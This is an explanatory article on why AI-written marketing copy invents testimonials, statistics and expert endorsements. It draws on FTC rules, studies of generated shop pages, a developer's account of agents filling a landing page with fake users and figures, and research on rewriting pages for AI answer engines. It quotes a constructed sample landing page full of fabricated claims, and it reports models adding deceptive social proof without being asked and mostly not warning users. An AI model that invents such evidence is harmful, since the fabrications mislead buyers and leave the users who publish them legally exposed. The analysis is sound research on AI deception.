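# Why AI-written marketing copy invents testimonials, statistics and expert endorsements

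## What counts as a fabricated credibility signal?

A language model is a computer system that has learned to predict the next piece of text and writes by doing so repeatedly. Businesses use these models to draft marketing copy such as product descriptions, emails and landing pages (the pages visitors reach after clicking an advertisement). Most marketing copy contains credibility signals, such as testimonials, statistics or expert endorsements, which give the reader a reason to believe the seller. A human copywriter has to get these from somewhere or knowingly make them up, but a language model can include them in a draft without anyone having supplied or requested them.

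Here is a constructed example, with an invented product. The brief, meaning the facts and instructions that the user gives the model, has two sentences: "Write a short landing page for Hourfold, a new scheduling app that syncs with Google Calendar and suggests meeting times. We launch next month and don't have any customers yet." A model might return this:

> Scheduling, beautifully simple. Hourfold syncs with Google Calendar and suggests meeting times. Trusted by 10,000 teams, it saves 37% of admin time and is recommended by productivity experts. "Hourfold gave me my Mondays back," says Maria Jensen, operations manager at Alder Dental. Plans start at [price]. Start your 14-day free trial today.

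Claim by claim, the copy sorts as follows.

| Words in the copy | Sort | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Scheduling, beautifully simple" | Puffery | No test could settle it |
| "syncs with Google Calendar and suggests meeting times" | Supported | The brief contains it |
| "Trusted by 10,000 teams" | Fabrication | The brief contradicts it |
| "saves 37% of admin time" | Fabrication | The brief gives no measurement, and outsiders could hardly have made one before launch |
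| "recommended by productivity experts" | Fabrication | The brief mentions no expert |
| Maria Jensen's quote | Fabrication | The app has no customers to quote |
| "[price]" | Placeholder | The brackets mark a gap |
| "14-day free trial" | Fabrication, though of an offer rather than a credibility signal | The brief mentions no trial |

A fabrication is a specific factual claim that the model makes without support from anything it was given or could know. Such a claim can still turn out to be true. Even if Hourfold runs a trial next spring and finds a saving of exactly 37%, the model fabricated the figure when it wrote the sentence. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, holds advertisers to a similar standard. Under its policy statement on advertising substantiation, a firm must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before the advertisement runs, and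 can't make up for inadequate support by creating entirely new support afterwards.

The definition also leaves out intent, which some related definitions include. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a paper on how manipulative web pages affect AI agents that browse them, makes intent to deceive or manipulate central to its definition of dark patterns, or deceptive design. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, classified a design as "deceptive" if it induces false beliefs through misstatements, misleading statements or omissions. This second test is easier to apply to the Hourfold page because it doesn't require deciding what, if anything, a language model intends.

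Puffery is praise too vague to check. The brief never mentioned beauty or simplicity, but "beautifully simple" commits the seller to nothing verifiable. The legal notion is somewhat wider. In *On Puffery* (2019), Rebecca Tushnet of Harvard Law School quotes a US appeals court that recognised two forms: a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on it, and a claim of superiority so general that it amounts to opinion. She objects that courts assume, without evidence, that consumers don't rely on puffery. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) also leaves alone boasts that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but it cites a case in which it refused to accept "electronic miracle", a seller's phrase for a television antenna, as puffery. The surrounding claims were so inflated that the phrase would help persuade buyers that the antenna was better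 than others.

"Recommended by productivity experts" is the hard case in the example. It is a factual claim that people with some expertise considered the app and recommended it, though it could be mistaken for puffery because it has no name or number and is hard to check. The FTC generally treats claims about expert opinion as claims of fact. It also expects an advertiser who writes ["doctors recommend"](placeholder) to have at least the level of support it advertises.

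<!-- I linked "doctors recommend" just above by mistake, and the link points nowhere. The quoted words should stay, but the link should go. --> By that standard, the phrase is a fabrication.

A placeholder is text openly marked as a gap for real material, such as "[customer quote here]". A quote from "Jane Doe, CEO of Acme Inc." does not qualify, though it may look like filler to a web designer, because it is not marked and a hurried user can publish it. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) similarly do not treat a commercial in which two unidentified shoppers chat about detergent as an endorsement, because viewers can see that it is fiction. Readers have no such clue when a quote is attributed to a named manager at a named dental practice.

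### What each signal asks the reader to infer

Credibility signals fall into three types: social proof, statistics and authority. These can take similar forms, so it helps to classify a signal by what it encourages readers to infer.

Social proof is evidence that other people have bought, used or liked something, offered as a reason to do the same. *DECEPTICON* lists activity messages, testimonials and user statistics among its forms. "Trusted by 10,000 teams" is social proof even though it contains a number, because it appeals to the choices of other teams. Mathur and colleagues connect such signals with the bandwagon effect, the tendency to value something more because others seem to value it.

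Readers infer more from a testimonial. They infer that Maria Jensen exists, that she has used Hourfold, and that it freed her Mondays. Under the US rule on consumer reviews, which the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) reproduces, a testimonial can be false on these same three points. Readers also take the quotation marks to mean that these were her exact words, and they are likely to conclude that Hourfold would do much the same for anyone. The FTC gives a similar example, in which three homeowners say that a heat pump cut their monthly bills by $100, $125 and $150. The advertisement probably conveys that buyers can generally expect such savings, and it is deceptive if fewer than 20% will save $100 or more, even though all three homeowners told the truth.

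Readers infer from a statistic that somebody measured something. "Saves 37% of admin time" means little unless someone recorded a group of users' hours with and without the app and compared them. The copy mentions none of this, and a reader can't even tell whose admin time it refers to. The precision of 37 probably still makes the claim more believable, since people rarely guess such a specific number.

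An appeal to authority relies on the judgement of someone better informed than the reader, such as an expert, a professional body or a certifying organisation. The reader has to infer that the endorser is qualified in the relevant field and applied that expertise to this product. Either inference can be wrong. In one of the FTC's examples, an "engineer" endorses a car, which is deceptive if the engineer's field is chemical engineering. In another, a manufacturer advertises approval by the "American Institute of Science", and consumers infer from the name alone that an independent body has tested the parts. A language model can invent an organisation's name as easily as a person's name like Maria Jensen.

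### Asked for, added or mistaken

People often run together three situations that differ in what the user wanted and in whether there was a fact to get right.

In the first case, the user asks for a fake review. Rytr, an AI writing service, offered "Testimonial & Review" as one of 43 uses, and the user needed to type only a few words. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, one user entered "this product" and "dog shampoo" and received a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner, describing reduced shedding and a shinier coat. Another asked about a roof inspection and received a review from someone claiming to be a roofer who had used the company for over two years. The agency alleged that such details had no relation to the user's input. These remain allegations, and the FTC set the settlement order aside on December 22, 2025. Its *Order Reopening and Setting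 Aside Order* found that the complaint had failed to plead a violation, because it never alleged that anyone had published the reviews and because the service had legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for a reviewer to edit.

The Hourfold page illustrates the second situation, which is the main subject here. The user asks for copy, and the model adds the evidence unasked. *Deception at Scale* (2025) documents related behaviour, finding deceptive designs in shop-page components that language models wrote. The user may not want to deceive anyone, and may not notice which sentences came from the brief, but the legal exposure is still real. The consumer review rule covers a business that disseminates a testimonial when it knew or should have known that the testimonialist doesn't exist, and a founder with no customers would find it hard to claim ignorance about Maria Jensen. The FTC cites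 civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

Some requests fall between these two, such as when a user writes "include a testimonials section" but supplies no testimonials. A placeholder would satisfy that request, so an invented quote still counts as unrequested fabrication unless the user made clear that invention was welcome.

The remaining case is ordinary factual error. This would happen if the brief had given Hourfold 1,200 customers and the copy said 12,000, or if a model writing about a famous app gave a user count that was three years out of date. In both examples, the copy can be checked against a correct figure. No correct figure exists for Hourfold's 37%, so accurate copy would leave a gap there or omit the claim.

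### How a language model comes to write such a page

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the brief, it calculates a probability for every token that could come first in the reply. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(reply | brief) = P(token 1 | brief) × P(token 2 | brief, token 1) × P(token 3 | brief, tokens 1 and 2) × …

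After "Trusted by", the next token might begin "10,000", "busy teams", or a bracketed gap. The brief, including its statement that Hourfold has no customers, affects the probability of each, but no separate step in the calculation counts customers. Many current systems write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some can search the web or read a company's files. Both give the model more text to predict from, but neither can find a Hourfold customer, because the app hasn't launched.

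The probabilities come from training, which usually has three parts. In pretraining, developers run the model over very large amounts of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. The usual penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is zero if the model was certain of the token and grows as p falls. A model absorbs many facts this way, which is why the definition of fabrication has to allow for what it "could know". But the penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the text, so a page that reads "trusted by 4,000 clinics" leads to the same adjustment whether or not the clinics exist.

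A model with only this training tends to continue a document, so it might add a third sentence to the Hourfold brief. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on example requests paired with good responses, and it learns to write a landing page when asked for one.

Preference training then changes which answers the model tends to give. People, or models standing in for them, rate or compare several responses to a request, and developers adjust the model to produce more responses like those that scored higher. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers use its scores to adjust the first. A score often covers the whole response, so unless the raters check individual claims, a high score for the Hourfold page makes its claim about 10,000 teams more likely, along with its tone and layout.

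## How often do models invent testimonials and numbers unasked?

No study seems to have measured this directly, by giving models a set of briefs and counting the claims in their copy that the briefs don't support. The two closest studies counted deceptive designs in pages and page components that models generated for imaginary shops. One found 11 endorsements or testimonials on 20 finished pages, while the other reported none in more than a thousand components. Any estimate of frequency depends on why these results differ and which study is closer to ordinary use.

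### An imaginary shoe shop asks for more sales

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT to build web pages for a small, fictitious shoe company that sold well-known brands alongside its own sneaker, "The Schu". The participants all knew some programming and used the free 2024 version of ChatGPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and switched to a smaller version of the model when a user reached the usage limit.

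Ten participants built a product catalogue, and ten built a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. In the first round they only had to get a working page. In the next two rounds they asked ChatGPT to change it so that more customers would buy The Schu or sign up for the newsletter. The researchers wanted ChatGPT to choose how to do this, so they kept only sessions with neutral prompts. These prompts could not name a design element such as a button, prescribe an operation such as adding or enlarging something, or use words such as "force". A participant could write "we need to get more people to buy our product", but a request to add a testimonials section would not have counted as neutral. This filter, along with checks for incomplete or unusable submissions, reduced 50 sessions to 20.

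The researchers then checked the first and final page of each session against a published catalogue of deceptive designs, plus four patterns they added. These are some of their counts.

| Pattern | First-round pages | Final pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsements or testimonials | 0 | 11 |
| Discounts | 0 | 18 |
| Limited-time messages | 0 | 11 |
| Low-stock messages | 0 | 7 |
| High-demand messages | 0 | 6 |
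| Made-up comparisons with other products | 0 | 2 |
| Visual prominence | 4 | 17 |

The figures count appearances rather than pages, so at most 11 of the 20 final pages had testimonials. Every final page had at least one deceptive pattern, and the average was five. Only six of the first-round pages had any, and none of those used social proof.

One final page carried the claim "Over 10,000 units sold!" about a shoe that had never existed. ChatGPT's explanation was that people often follow what others buy, so a large sales figure might prompt them to buy too. Similar explanations were common. Krauß and colleagues counted 16 appeals to social proof in the replies that accompanied the final pages.

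The request for more sales or sign-ups probably caused much of the increase from 0 to 11. The study can't quite establish this, because it had no control group that revised its pages twice without such a goal, and repeated revision could also have filled the pages with extra sections.

In 16 of the 20 sessions, the researchers found that ChatGPT said nothing about problems with the design. The other four contained faint hints, and only one of those concerned reviews. It told the user to adjust the review text "to reflect actual customer feedback if available", which leaves the invented reviews in place if the shop has no feedback. Another reply proposed loyalty points, "even if imaginary for now". The remaining two suggested adjusting the items and prices and taking some care with a pre-ticked newsletter box.

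Most participants (17) said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the result, and the same number thought the person who wrote the prompts was responsible for the page's effects. When asked directly about the morality of the design, nine judged it positively, five were neutral and six judged it negatively. Only four of the six gave clear ethical reasons, and two of those mentioned fake reviews or a false review count. Another participant noticed that the page "invents fake reviews" but still considered it legitimate. However, none of the participants was about to publish anything, and the researchers acknowledge that the artificial setting may have made participants less concerned than they would have been with a real shop.

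To see whether the problem was limited to ChatGPT, the team replayed the prompts from five sessions, chosen because they had produced especially many or especially few deceptive patterns, on Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's final pages contained two endorsements or testimonials, the same number as ChatGPT's pages from those sessions, and Gemini's contained none. Gemini's count may understate the problem, because it sometimes described a change without making it in the code, and its written advice did recommend social proof. Only Claude gave an explicit legal and ethical warning, and it did so once. All three models have since been replaced by their makers, so these results are best read as a record of 2024.

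### A thousand components with no testimonials

For *Deception at Scale*, researchers at the University of California San Diego had four 2025 models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) generate 1,080 shop components, such as search panels, shopping carts and deal banners. Each model produced 15 types of component, six times under each of three sets of instructions. The baseline set mentioned nobody's interests. A second set added nine business rules, starting with "Maximize sales and revenue", and a third added seven usability rules. The models also had to explain their design choices, which helped the annotators decide whether a design was deceptive.

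The annotators found at least one deceptive design in 603 components, or 55.8% of the total. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 60.7%. Business rules raised the overall rate from 52.5% to 68.3%. The usability rules lowered it from the same 52.5% to 46.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 55.8% figure includes many designs that fabricate nothing, so it is not a rate of fabrication. Of the 1,061 deceptive instances, 671 were what the catalogue calls interface interference, which means using the page's presentation to steer users. Of these, 226 involved colour, such as a button made red to create urgency. Another 114 involved missing information, such as a sign-up form with no privacy policy. Social engineering, the category that includes social proof, made up only 149 instances, and 47 of those played on loss or guilt, particularly to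 stop people cancelling a membership. The researchers observed no endorsements of the kind that Krauß and colleagues had counted.

Business rules didn't change these results much. They added 210 deceptive instances to the baseline total, including 175 of interface interference and 31 of social engineering.

Social engineering made up 91.0% of the deceptive instances on shopping sites designed by people, against 14.0% in the generated components. The first figure comes from the San Diego team's mapping of an earlier survey by Mathur and colleagues onto the same categories. Some of the gap might come from the annotators' close attention to colour, which they could judge partly because the models had explained their choices. But leaving out all 226 colour instances raises the share of social engineering in the generated components only to about 18%.

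The team then tried to lower the numbers by changing the instructions. They generated 216 more components, using two of the models, six of the component types and three new prompts. The first prompt told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs. The second described what such designs do, including exploiting people's desire to conform. The third listed twelve human values, such as autonomy, privacy and informed consent.

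| Instructions | Components with a deceptive design (of 72) | Instances of social engineering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 39 | 11 |
| Usability rules | 41 | 10 |
| Avoid deception | 35 | 11 |
| Definition of deception | 33 | 12 |
| Human values | 28 | 11 |

The values prompt did best, with deceptive designs in 38.9% of components, compared with 54.2% at baseline. But the differences across the five conditions weren't statistically significant (p = 0.21), and nearly all the improvement came from Gemini, whose count fell from 22 to 11 while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. The last column is more discouraging for the question here, because the prompts reduced visual steering and forced actions but left social engineering unchanged. None of the prompts told the model to leave out facts it hadn't been given, although the values prompt mentioned providing accurate information.

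### Why the two studies disagree

The obvious difference between the studies is that one asked for whole pages and the other for isolated parts. *Deception at Scale* gives this as the likely reason for the missing endorsements. This is plausible, since a search panel has no natural place for a customer quote, but comparing the conditions shows that it can't be the whole explanation.

| Output | Sales or sign-up goal in the prompt | Stage | Endorsements or testimonials |
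| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 whole pages | No | First round | 0 |
| 20 whole pages | Yes | Third round | 11 |
| 360 components | No | Single request | None reported |
| 360 components | Yes | Single request | None reported |

Whole pages without a commercial goal had no testimonials either. A commercial goal wasn't enough by itself, since the component prompts produced no testimonials despite stating one more bluntly than any shoe-shop participant was likely to. Testimonials appeared only when the model revised a whole page to increase sales or sign-ups. Neither study asked for a whole page with a sales goal in the first prompt, so it is unclear whether the repeated revisions mattered, though this would be easy to test.

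Another possible explanation is that the two teams applied the coding scheme differently, even though they used the same catalogue. One of the 15 components was a display of user ratings. The prompt supplied no ratings, told the model to make the component look like part of a real shop, and added "Do not use general placeholder text". The models presumably had to make the ratings up, yet the researchers reported no endorsements. I suspect the annotators accepted the ratings because the request called for them, but the researchers don't say so.

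The annotations of product lists support the same conclusion. In 24 cases, the annotators marked a high rating as deceptive because the component didn't show how many people had given it. They classed this as "sneaking" because it withheld context. A model could have avoided that label by inventing a number of raters.

The two studies also had no models in common. Newer models may have been less likely to invent testimonials, though they still produced deceptive designs. The San Diego team excluded JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive, but that is unlikely to matter here because a testimonial needs only text.

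### Invented shops and uncounted facts

Both studies used imaginary shops, which is a limitation because nobody could check a claim against a real business. Krauß and colleagues point out that ChatGPT had made up the prices and product properties as well as the testimonials, which made it impossible to assess their correctness. Some invention was also unavoidable, because a catalogue page needs products to display, and a user who supplies none should expect sample products and prices.

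The counts also measure deceptive designs, not false claims. They include a pulsing yellow button, which asserts nothing, but may leave out an invented claim about a shoe's material. A line such as "doctors recommend" would presumably count as one endorsement whether or not any doctors had been asked.

Researchers could do better without a real shop. Fabrication, as defined earlier, depends on what the model was given, so they could check each claim against the prompt. Both teams released their material, so someone could recount it this way.

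### Fabrications on pages for real products

Unlike the imaginary shops, Mayasura had an owner who knew which claims were true. In *The Illusion of the One-Day Build*, the developer 0x41414141 describes using AI agents to build it, an open-source tool for creating brands, in a single day. The agents' task was to build a professional software product. The product had no users, but its landing page had six testimonials with names and job titles, including one from "Sarah Chen, Brand Manager at Elevate Creative". The page also claimed "10,000+ brands", "50,000+ products", "1,000,000+ visitors" and "99% satisfaction".

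The inventions went well beyond social proof. The page had a row of made-up company logos, a cost comparison with competitors whose prices the developer had never checked, and buttons for a free trial that didn't exist. Inside the application, analytics charts showed random numbers. The developer deleted 1,462 lines from the landing page and replaced the large round figures with ones that could be confirmed in the code, such as 16 templates and 34 fonts. The clean-up took two and a quarter hours. The developer believes it would have been prevented by one instruction telling the agents that the project had no users and not to generate social proof or fake statistics, but doesn't report testing this.

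This is one undated, pseudonymous account that doesn't identify the model and carries advertisements for the poster's services, so it can't show how often this happens. It does suggest that models can invent testimonials for a typical software landing page without repeated requests for more sales. The Hourfold brief states outright that there are no users. The developer hadn't told the agents this, and neither of the two studies included such a brief, so none of this evidence tests the Hourfold situation.

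The name Sarah Chen is a small clue that such pages aren't isolated. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to make up experts and recorded the names. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in about two thirds of 30 responses from one 2025 version of Claude, and "Sarah Chen" in up to 13% of responses from another. They then searched the web for the most common names and found some of them in testimonials on commercial sites, as satisfied clients and course reviewers.

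These are examples, and there is no count of how many sites carry them. Real people also have these names, and it is harder to confirm that a happy customer doesn't exist than that a professor at a named university doesn't. Even when a testimonial is certainly invented, the page doesn't show whether its owner asked for one. The names are also becoming less useful as a clue, since Elena Vasquez appeared in only 10% of responses from Claude Opus 4.7, the newest version tested.

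### Rytr, from complaint to reversal

Rytr's users asked for reviews, so their case bears only on how much detail a model adds to a request that contains almost none. Besides the dog shampoo and roofing reviews, the FTC's *Complaint* describes a user who entered only the name and number of a replica Gucci canvas bag. The resulting review described the bag as having a capacity of eight litres and a hard-shell exterior. The user had supplied neither detail, and a hard shell would be unusual on a canvas bag.

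The complaint also reports that after the feature launched in April 2021, 24 subscribers generated more than 10,000 reviews each, and one generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. These numbers measure demand for reviews. The FTC quoted selected sessions and didn't report what percentage of reviews contained unsupported details, so the case doesn't give a fabrication rate either.

The FTC published its complaint in September 2024 and approved a final settlement order that December, with two commissioners dissenting. The order barred Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. It also required twenty years of compliance reporting, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the agency to review past orders for undue burdens on AI innovation. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in connection with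 that review, with the company's consent, and a web search found no later step to restore it.

The reversal was made on legal grounds, and the commissioners didn't find that Rytr's reviews contained only what users had typed. The quoted reviews are therefore still useful as illustrations, though no court has tested the allegations. The agency hasn't given up on fake reviews, either. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the decision as a shift from pursuing the tools to pursuing those who publish the reviews.

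### The missing audit of 2026 models

A search of one preprint archive found no audits that count fabricated claims in marketing copy from 2026 models. The closest work was *LandingAgent*, in which Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare a system for generating landing pages with simply prompting a model for a page. Citing earlier research, they warn that direct prompting can lead to invented features, customer evidence and performance numbers.

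Baek and colleagues' system first turns the user's material into a structured brief. A later step scores the draft out of five for faithfulness to the brief, including whether the brief supports its claims. Any draft that scores below four goes back for revision, up to a fixed limit. They report that the full system stayed closer to the brief than direct prompting did. A faithfulness score like this is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how many testimonials are invented per page.

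## What does web text teach a model about persuasive copy?

The web text used in pretraining contains many finished sales pages but very little of the evidence behind them. This is probably why a model can put a convincing customer quote under a list of benefits without having learned that the quote must come from a real customer. This explanation fits both the data and the training method, but it is an inference.

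### How much of the text is selling something

Open research on language models usually starts with data from Common Crawl, a foundation that offers free copies of web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) removed noisy and duplicate pages from 1.6 trillion tokens of this data and sorted the remaining 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats. They used small classifiers trained to imitate a much larger model's labels. On pages whose format the larger model labeled with high confidence, the classifier gave the same label about 92% of the time.

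Product pages made up 11.5% of the tokens, second to personal blogs (22.9%) and ahead of news articles (9.0%). The table also lists four other formats in which organisations promote themselves or customers give opinions. Its last two columns show the shares after each of two common quality filters.

| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
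| Organisation's news, such as press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Organisation's "about" page | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Sum | 20.7% | 8.8% | 6.3% |

The sum is only a rough guide to how much of the text is commercial. It includes some non-commercial text, since the organisations include universities and government agencies, and "product page" covers university course descriptions. It also misses some commercial text because each page gets only one format, so a blog post that recommends a mattress counts as a blog post, and a shop's catalogue counts as a content listing.

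FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a model scores highly for educational value. DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Both filters remove most product pages, but many remain. If product pages make up 2.8% of a training set of one trillion tokens, they account for 28 billion tokens, or about 28 million pages if a page averages 1,000 tokens.

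Neither filter checks whether a page is true. Wettig and colleagues say their own categories also miss factual errors, among other things. A clearly written but invented case study could pass as easily as a real one.

### The quote without the customer

Sales pages usually follow the same order: a headline, some benefits, customer quotes, a number or two, and a call to action (the button or sentence that prompts the reader to buy). During pretraining, the model predicts each of these from the text before it. After a list of benefits and the heading "What our customers say", the next token is very often an opening quotation mark. A sentence about saved time or money is likely to follow, and then a name, a job title and a company. After training on enough of these pages, the model is likely to predict a testimonial at that point based on position alone.

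The evidence for the quote is somewhere else. It might be an email from the customer or a note from a sales call, and the seller has no reason to publish either. The probability that a quote comes next therefore mixes two kinds of seller:

P(quote | page) = P(quote | page, happy customer) × P(happy customer | page) + P(quote | page, no happy customer) × P(no happy customer | page)

Suppose 80% of sellers whose pages reach this point have a happy customer, and three quarters of those sellers print a quote. The other 20% are honest and print nothing. The share of pages with a quote is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.6. A model trained on these pages learns to produce a quote 60% of the time, because it never sees which sellers had customers. It would do so even for a seller with no customers, while an honest copywriter would leave the quote out.

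Web text rarely shows a model how to write copy for a seller who has nothing to quote. Those sellers usually leave the section out, and few publish an explanation. The instructions given to copywriters stay private, so a model rarely sees "we don't have any customers yet" followed by the page a careful writer produced from it.

The same thing happens with numbers. This table shows what might follow "Trusted by" on 1,000 hypothetical pages. The penalty is the −log p from the first section, using natural logarithms.

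| Words after "Trusted by" | Pages | Learned probability | Penalty when these words come next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A count, such as "10,000 teams" | 600 | 0.600 | 0.51 |
| A vague group, such as "busy teams" | 300 | 0.300 | 1.20 |
| A named customer | 95 | 0.095 | 2.35 |
| A bracketed gap | 5 | 0.005 | 5.30 |

A model gets the lowest average penalty on these pages by matching their frequencies, as the third column does. The table would be the same even if 100 of the 600 counts were false.

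Three of the four continuations claim that the product has users. For Hourfold, the unlaunched scheduling app from the first section, only the bracketed placeholder would be honest, and it has a probability of 0.5%. Once the model has written "Trusted by", it is unlikely to avoid a fabrication. It had a better chance just before, when it could have left the line out.

The model can also use information other than the position on the page. Pages for unreleased products often say "coming soon" and invite visitors to join a waiting list, and they presumably contain fewer customer counts. A model could learn from them that "Trusted by" is less likely when a product launches next month. This is an imperfect substitute for knowing whether customers exist, but it should make the model less likely to claim that Hourfold has them.

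A more serious objection is that web text contains plenty of placeholders, so models have seen blanks where facts should be. Copywriting guides print model testimonials with "[customer name]" in them, and letter templates leave gaps for names and dates. Models have clearly learned this form, since a chatbot asked for a cover letter will often sign it "[Your Name]".

But a template is usually marked as one, for example by the word "template" or an instruction to fill in the gaps. A model can learn to produce brackets after those signals and finished text elsewhere. "Write a landing page" sounds more like a request for finished text. Some templates even teach a model to fill the gaps, because designers often put an imaginary customer in the testimonial slot of a sample website. Wettig and colleagues' format categories don't include templates, so their figures can't show how common templates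 with gaps or with imaginary customers are.

### What sellers had reason to publish

The argument so far holds even if every sales page is honest. But sellers usually choose between two versions of a page by comparing orders or sign-ups, so a made-up customer count that raises sales will stay on the page unless somebody also checks it.

In 2019, Mathur and colleagues crawled about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the sites, or about 11%. More popular sites were more likely to have them. Many of these patterns involve pressure or awkward design rather than deception, so the team checked for deception separately. They revisited sites every four hours for five days to see whether countdown timers restarted, and inspected page code to find the source of activity messages such as "35 people added this item to cart".

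"Dark Patterns at Scale", a study of shopping websites, found 234 deceptive design patterns on 183 sites. Most (157) were countdown timers whose offers continued after the deadline. Of the 313 activity messages in the study, 29 were deceptive, and many of those used a random number generator to produce a count of current viewers. The clothing reseller thredUP attached made-up names and places to products that it always described as just sold.

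Testimonials were harder to judge. The team looked for a form where customers could submit them and searched for the same wording elsewhere, and identified 12 of unclear origin. One hockey shop's testimonials also appeared on a different jersey site under different customer names.

Some sellers had bought deceptive messages ready-made from outside companies. The researchers identified 22 companies that supplied activity messages and found their code on 1,066 of the shopping sites. One of them, Boost, had a web page called "Fake it till you make it" on how to create fake orders. Another advertised a plugin that invented orders for products the seller selected.

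The 183 sites are less than 2% of those surveyed. This is a minimum, because the crawler examined only text on product, cart and checkout pages, and the team left out activity messages generated on shops' own servers, which it couldn't inspect. Even so, the figure doesn't suggest that most social proof is false. The false messages may also affect a model less than the number of sites suggests, because a crawl that saves a page without running its code will miss counts generated in the visitor's browser. It will still pick up testimonials written into the page.

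Estimates for reviews are higher and less certain. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reports a December 2024 analysis by the Transparency Company, which examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services and judged nearly 14% likely to be fake. The company describes itself as a watchdog, but detecting fake reviews is its business, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Amazon has the opposite interest, and it says that outsiders lack the data needed to spot abuse. The 14% is one interested party's estimate for three sectors and shouldn't be applied to reviews in general.

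A model could learn to fabricate from honest pages alone, since they show the form of persuasive copy. False pages remove one possible correction, which is learning to tell invented customers from real ones. A model might learn this if the two looked different, but a seller who invents a customer tries to make the result look real.

### Copy rewritten for AI answers

Sellers now also write for AI systems that answer questions from web pages. Rewriting a page so that these systems give it more space is called generative engine optimization. In the experiment that introduced this practice, the most successful rewrites added quotations and statistics, the same kinds of evidence that AI-written marketing copy invents.

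*GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) collected 10,000 queries with the top five Google results for each, and held out 1,000 of them to test nine ways of rewriting a page. For each test query, a language model rewrote one of the five pages, picked at random, and GPT-3.5 answered the query using all five. The paper then measured the share of the answer that cited the rewritten page, giving earlier sentences more weight. It multiplied each sentence's word count by e^(−position / number of sentences), so a word in the last sentence of a long answer counted a little over a third as much as a word in the first.

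| Rewrite | Position-weighted share of the answer | Change from the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.3 | – |
| More keywords from the query | 17.7 | −8% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | +41% |

For the statistics rewrite, Aggarwal and colleagues told the model to replace qualitative discussion with quantitative statistics wherever possible. They list this among the methods that improve presentation without requiring extra content, but their own example suggests that it does add content. The model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a passage about robots disrupting work, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. The example gives no source for the figure and doesn't make clear what "involvement" would measure. In another example, a rewrite added a survey by "The International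 Chocolate Consumption Research Group" to a sentence about Swiss chocolate, and visibility rose by 132.4%.

The paper describes these examples as adding no substantial new information, but a 70% increase is a specific factual claim. Unless the model recalled the figure from training or found it elsewhere on the page, it made the figure up. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) lists as one of the experiment's limitations that it did not strongly require added statistics and references to be true. The GEO results therefore measure the benefit of adding apparent evidence, whether or not it is real.

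Later researchers have tightened the instructions. In *AgenticGEO* (2026), the prompt for adding quotations requires them to be accurate, and the prompt for citations calls for about five or six credible sources. Both prompts forbid making them up, but the only input either one lists is the text to be rewritten. Without a search tool, the model has to draw real quotations and sources from what it learned in training.

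The gain of about 40% has also become a marketing claim. Martinez points out that it applies only when the AI system has already retrieved the page. It doesn't mean that 40% more people will find the page or click on it. When Aggarwal and colleagues tested Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, quotations raised the position-weighted share by about a fifth and statistics by 9%. The test covered 200 examples, and they uploaded the texts as files, so it didn't measure whether Perplexity would have found the pages by itself.

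Broader tests have been less favourable. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) evaluated such methods across several domains, with up to ten competing pages using them at once. Martinez describes its findings as contrary to the original ones but doesn't treat them as a refutation, because it measured a different outcome. *E-GEO* (2025) matched more than 13,000 shopping queries with Amazon listings and tested fifteen hand-written rewriting strategies. A rewriting prompt improved by automated search beat all fifteen by a wide margin. Martinez concludes that generic tricks transfer poorly, though he thinks the more modest finding has held up: figures and quotations that are easy to extract can help an AI system use a page.

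Sellers' beliefs about what works may shape web text as much as what actually works. A shop owner who reads that statistics raise visibility by 40% has a reason to add some, and asking a language model is the cheapest way to do it. Competition adds pressure. When Aggarwal and colleagues added statistics to all five pages at once, the lowest-ranked page gained 97.9% in visibility and the top-ranked page lost 20.6%. New sellers often rank low and have few real numbers, so they may be especially tempted to invent some.

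### Generated copy as training text

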